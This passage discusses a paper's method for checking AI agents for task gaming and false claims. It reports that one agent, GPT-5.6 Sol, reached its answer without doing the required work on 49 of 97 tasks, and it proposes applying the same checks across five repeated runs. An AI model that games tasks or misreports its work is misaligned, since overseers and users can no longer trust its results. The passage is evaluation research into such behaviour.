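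The paper's checks for gaming and false claims each used one run per task, so they show how often an agent misbehaved but not whether it would do so again on the same task. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reached its answer without doing the required work on 49 of 97 tasks. The researchers saved the output of every repeated run, so they could apply the same checks to all five runs of each task and count how often the result recurs.
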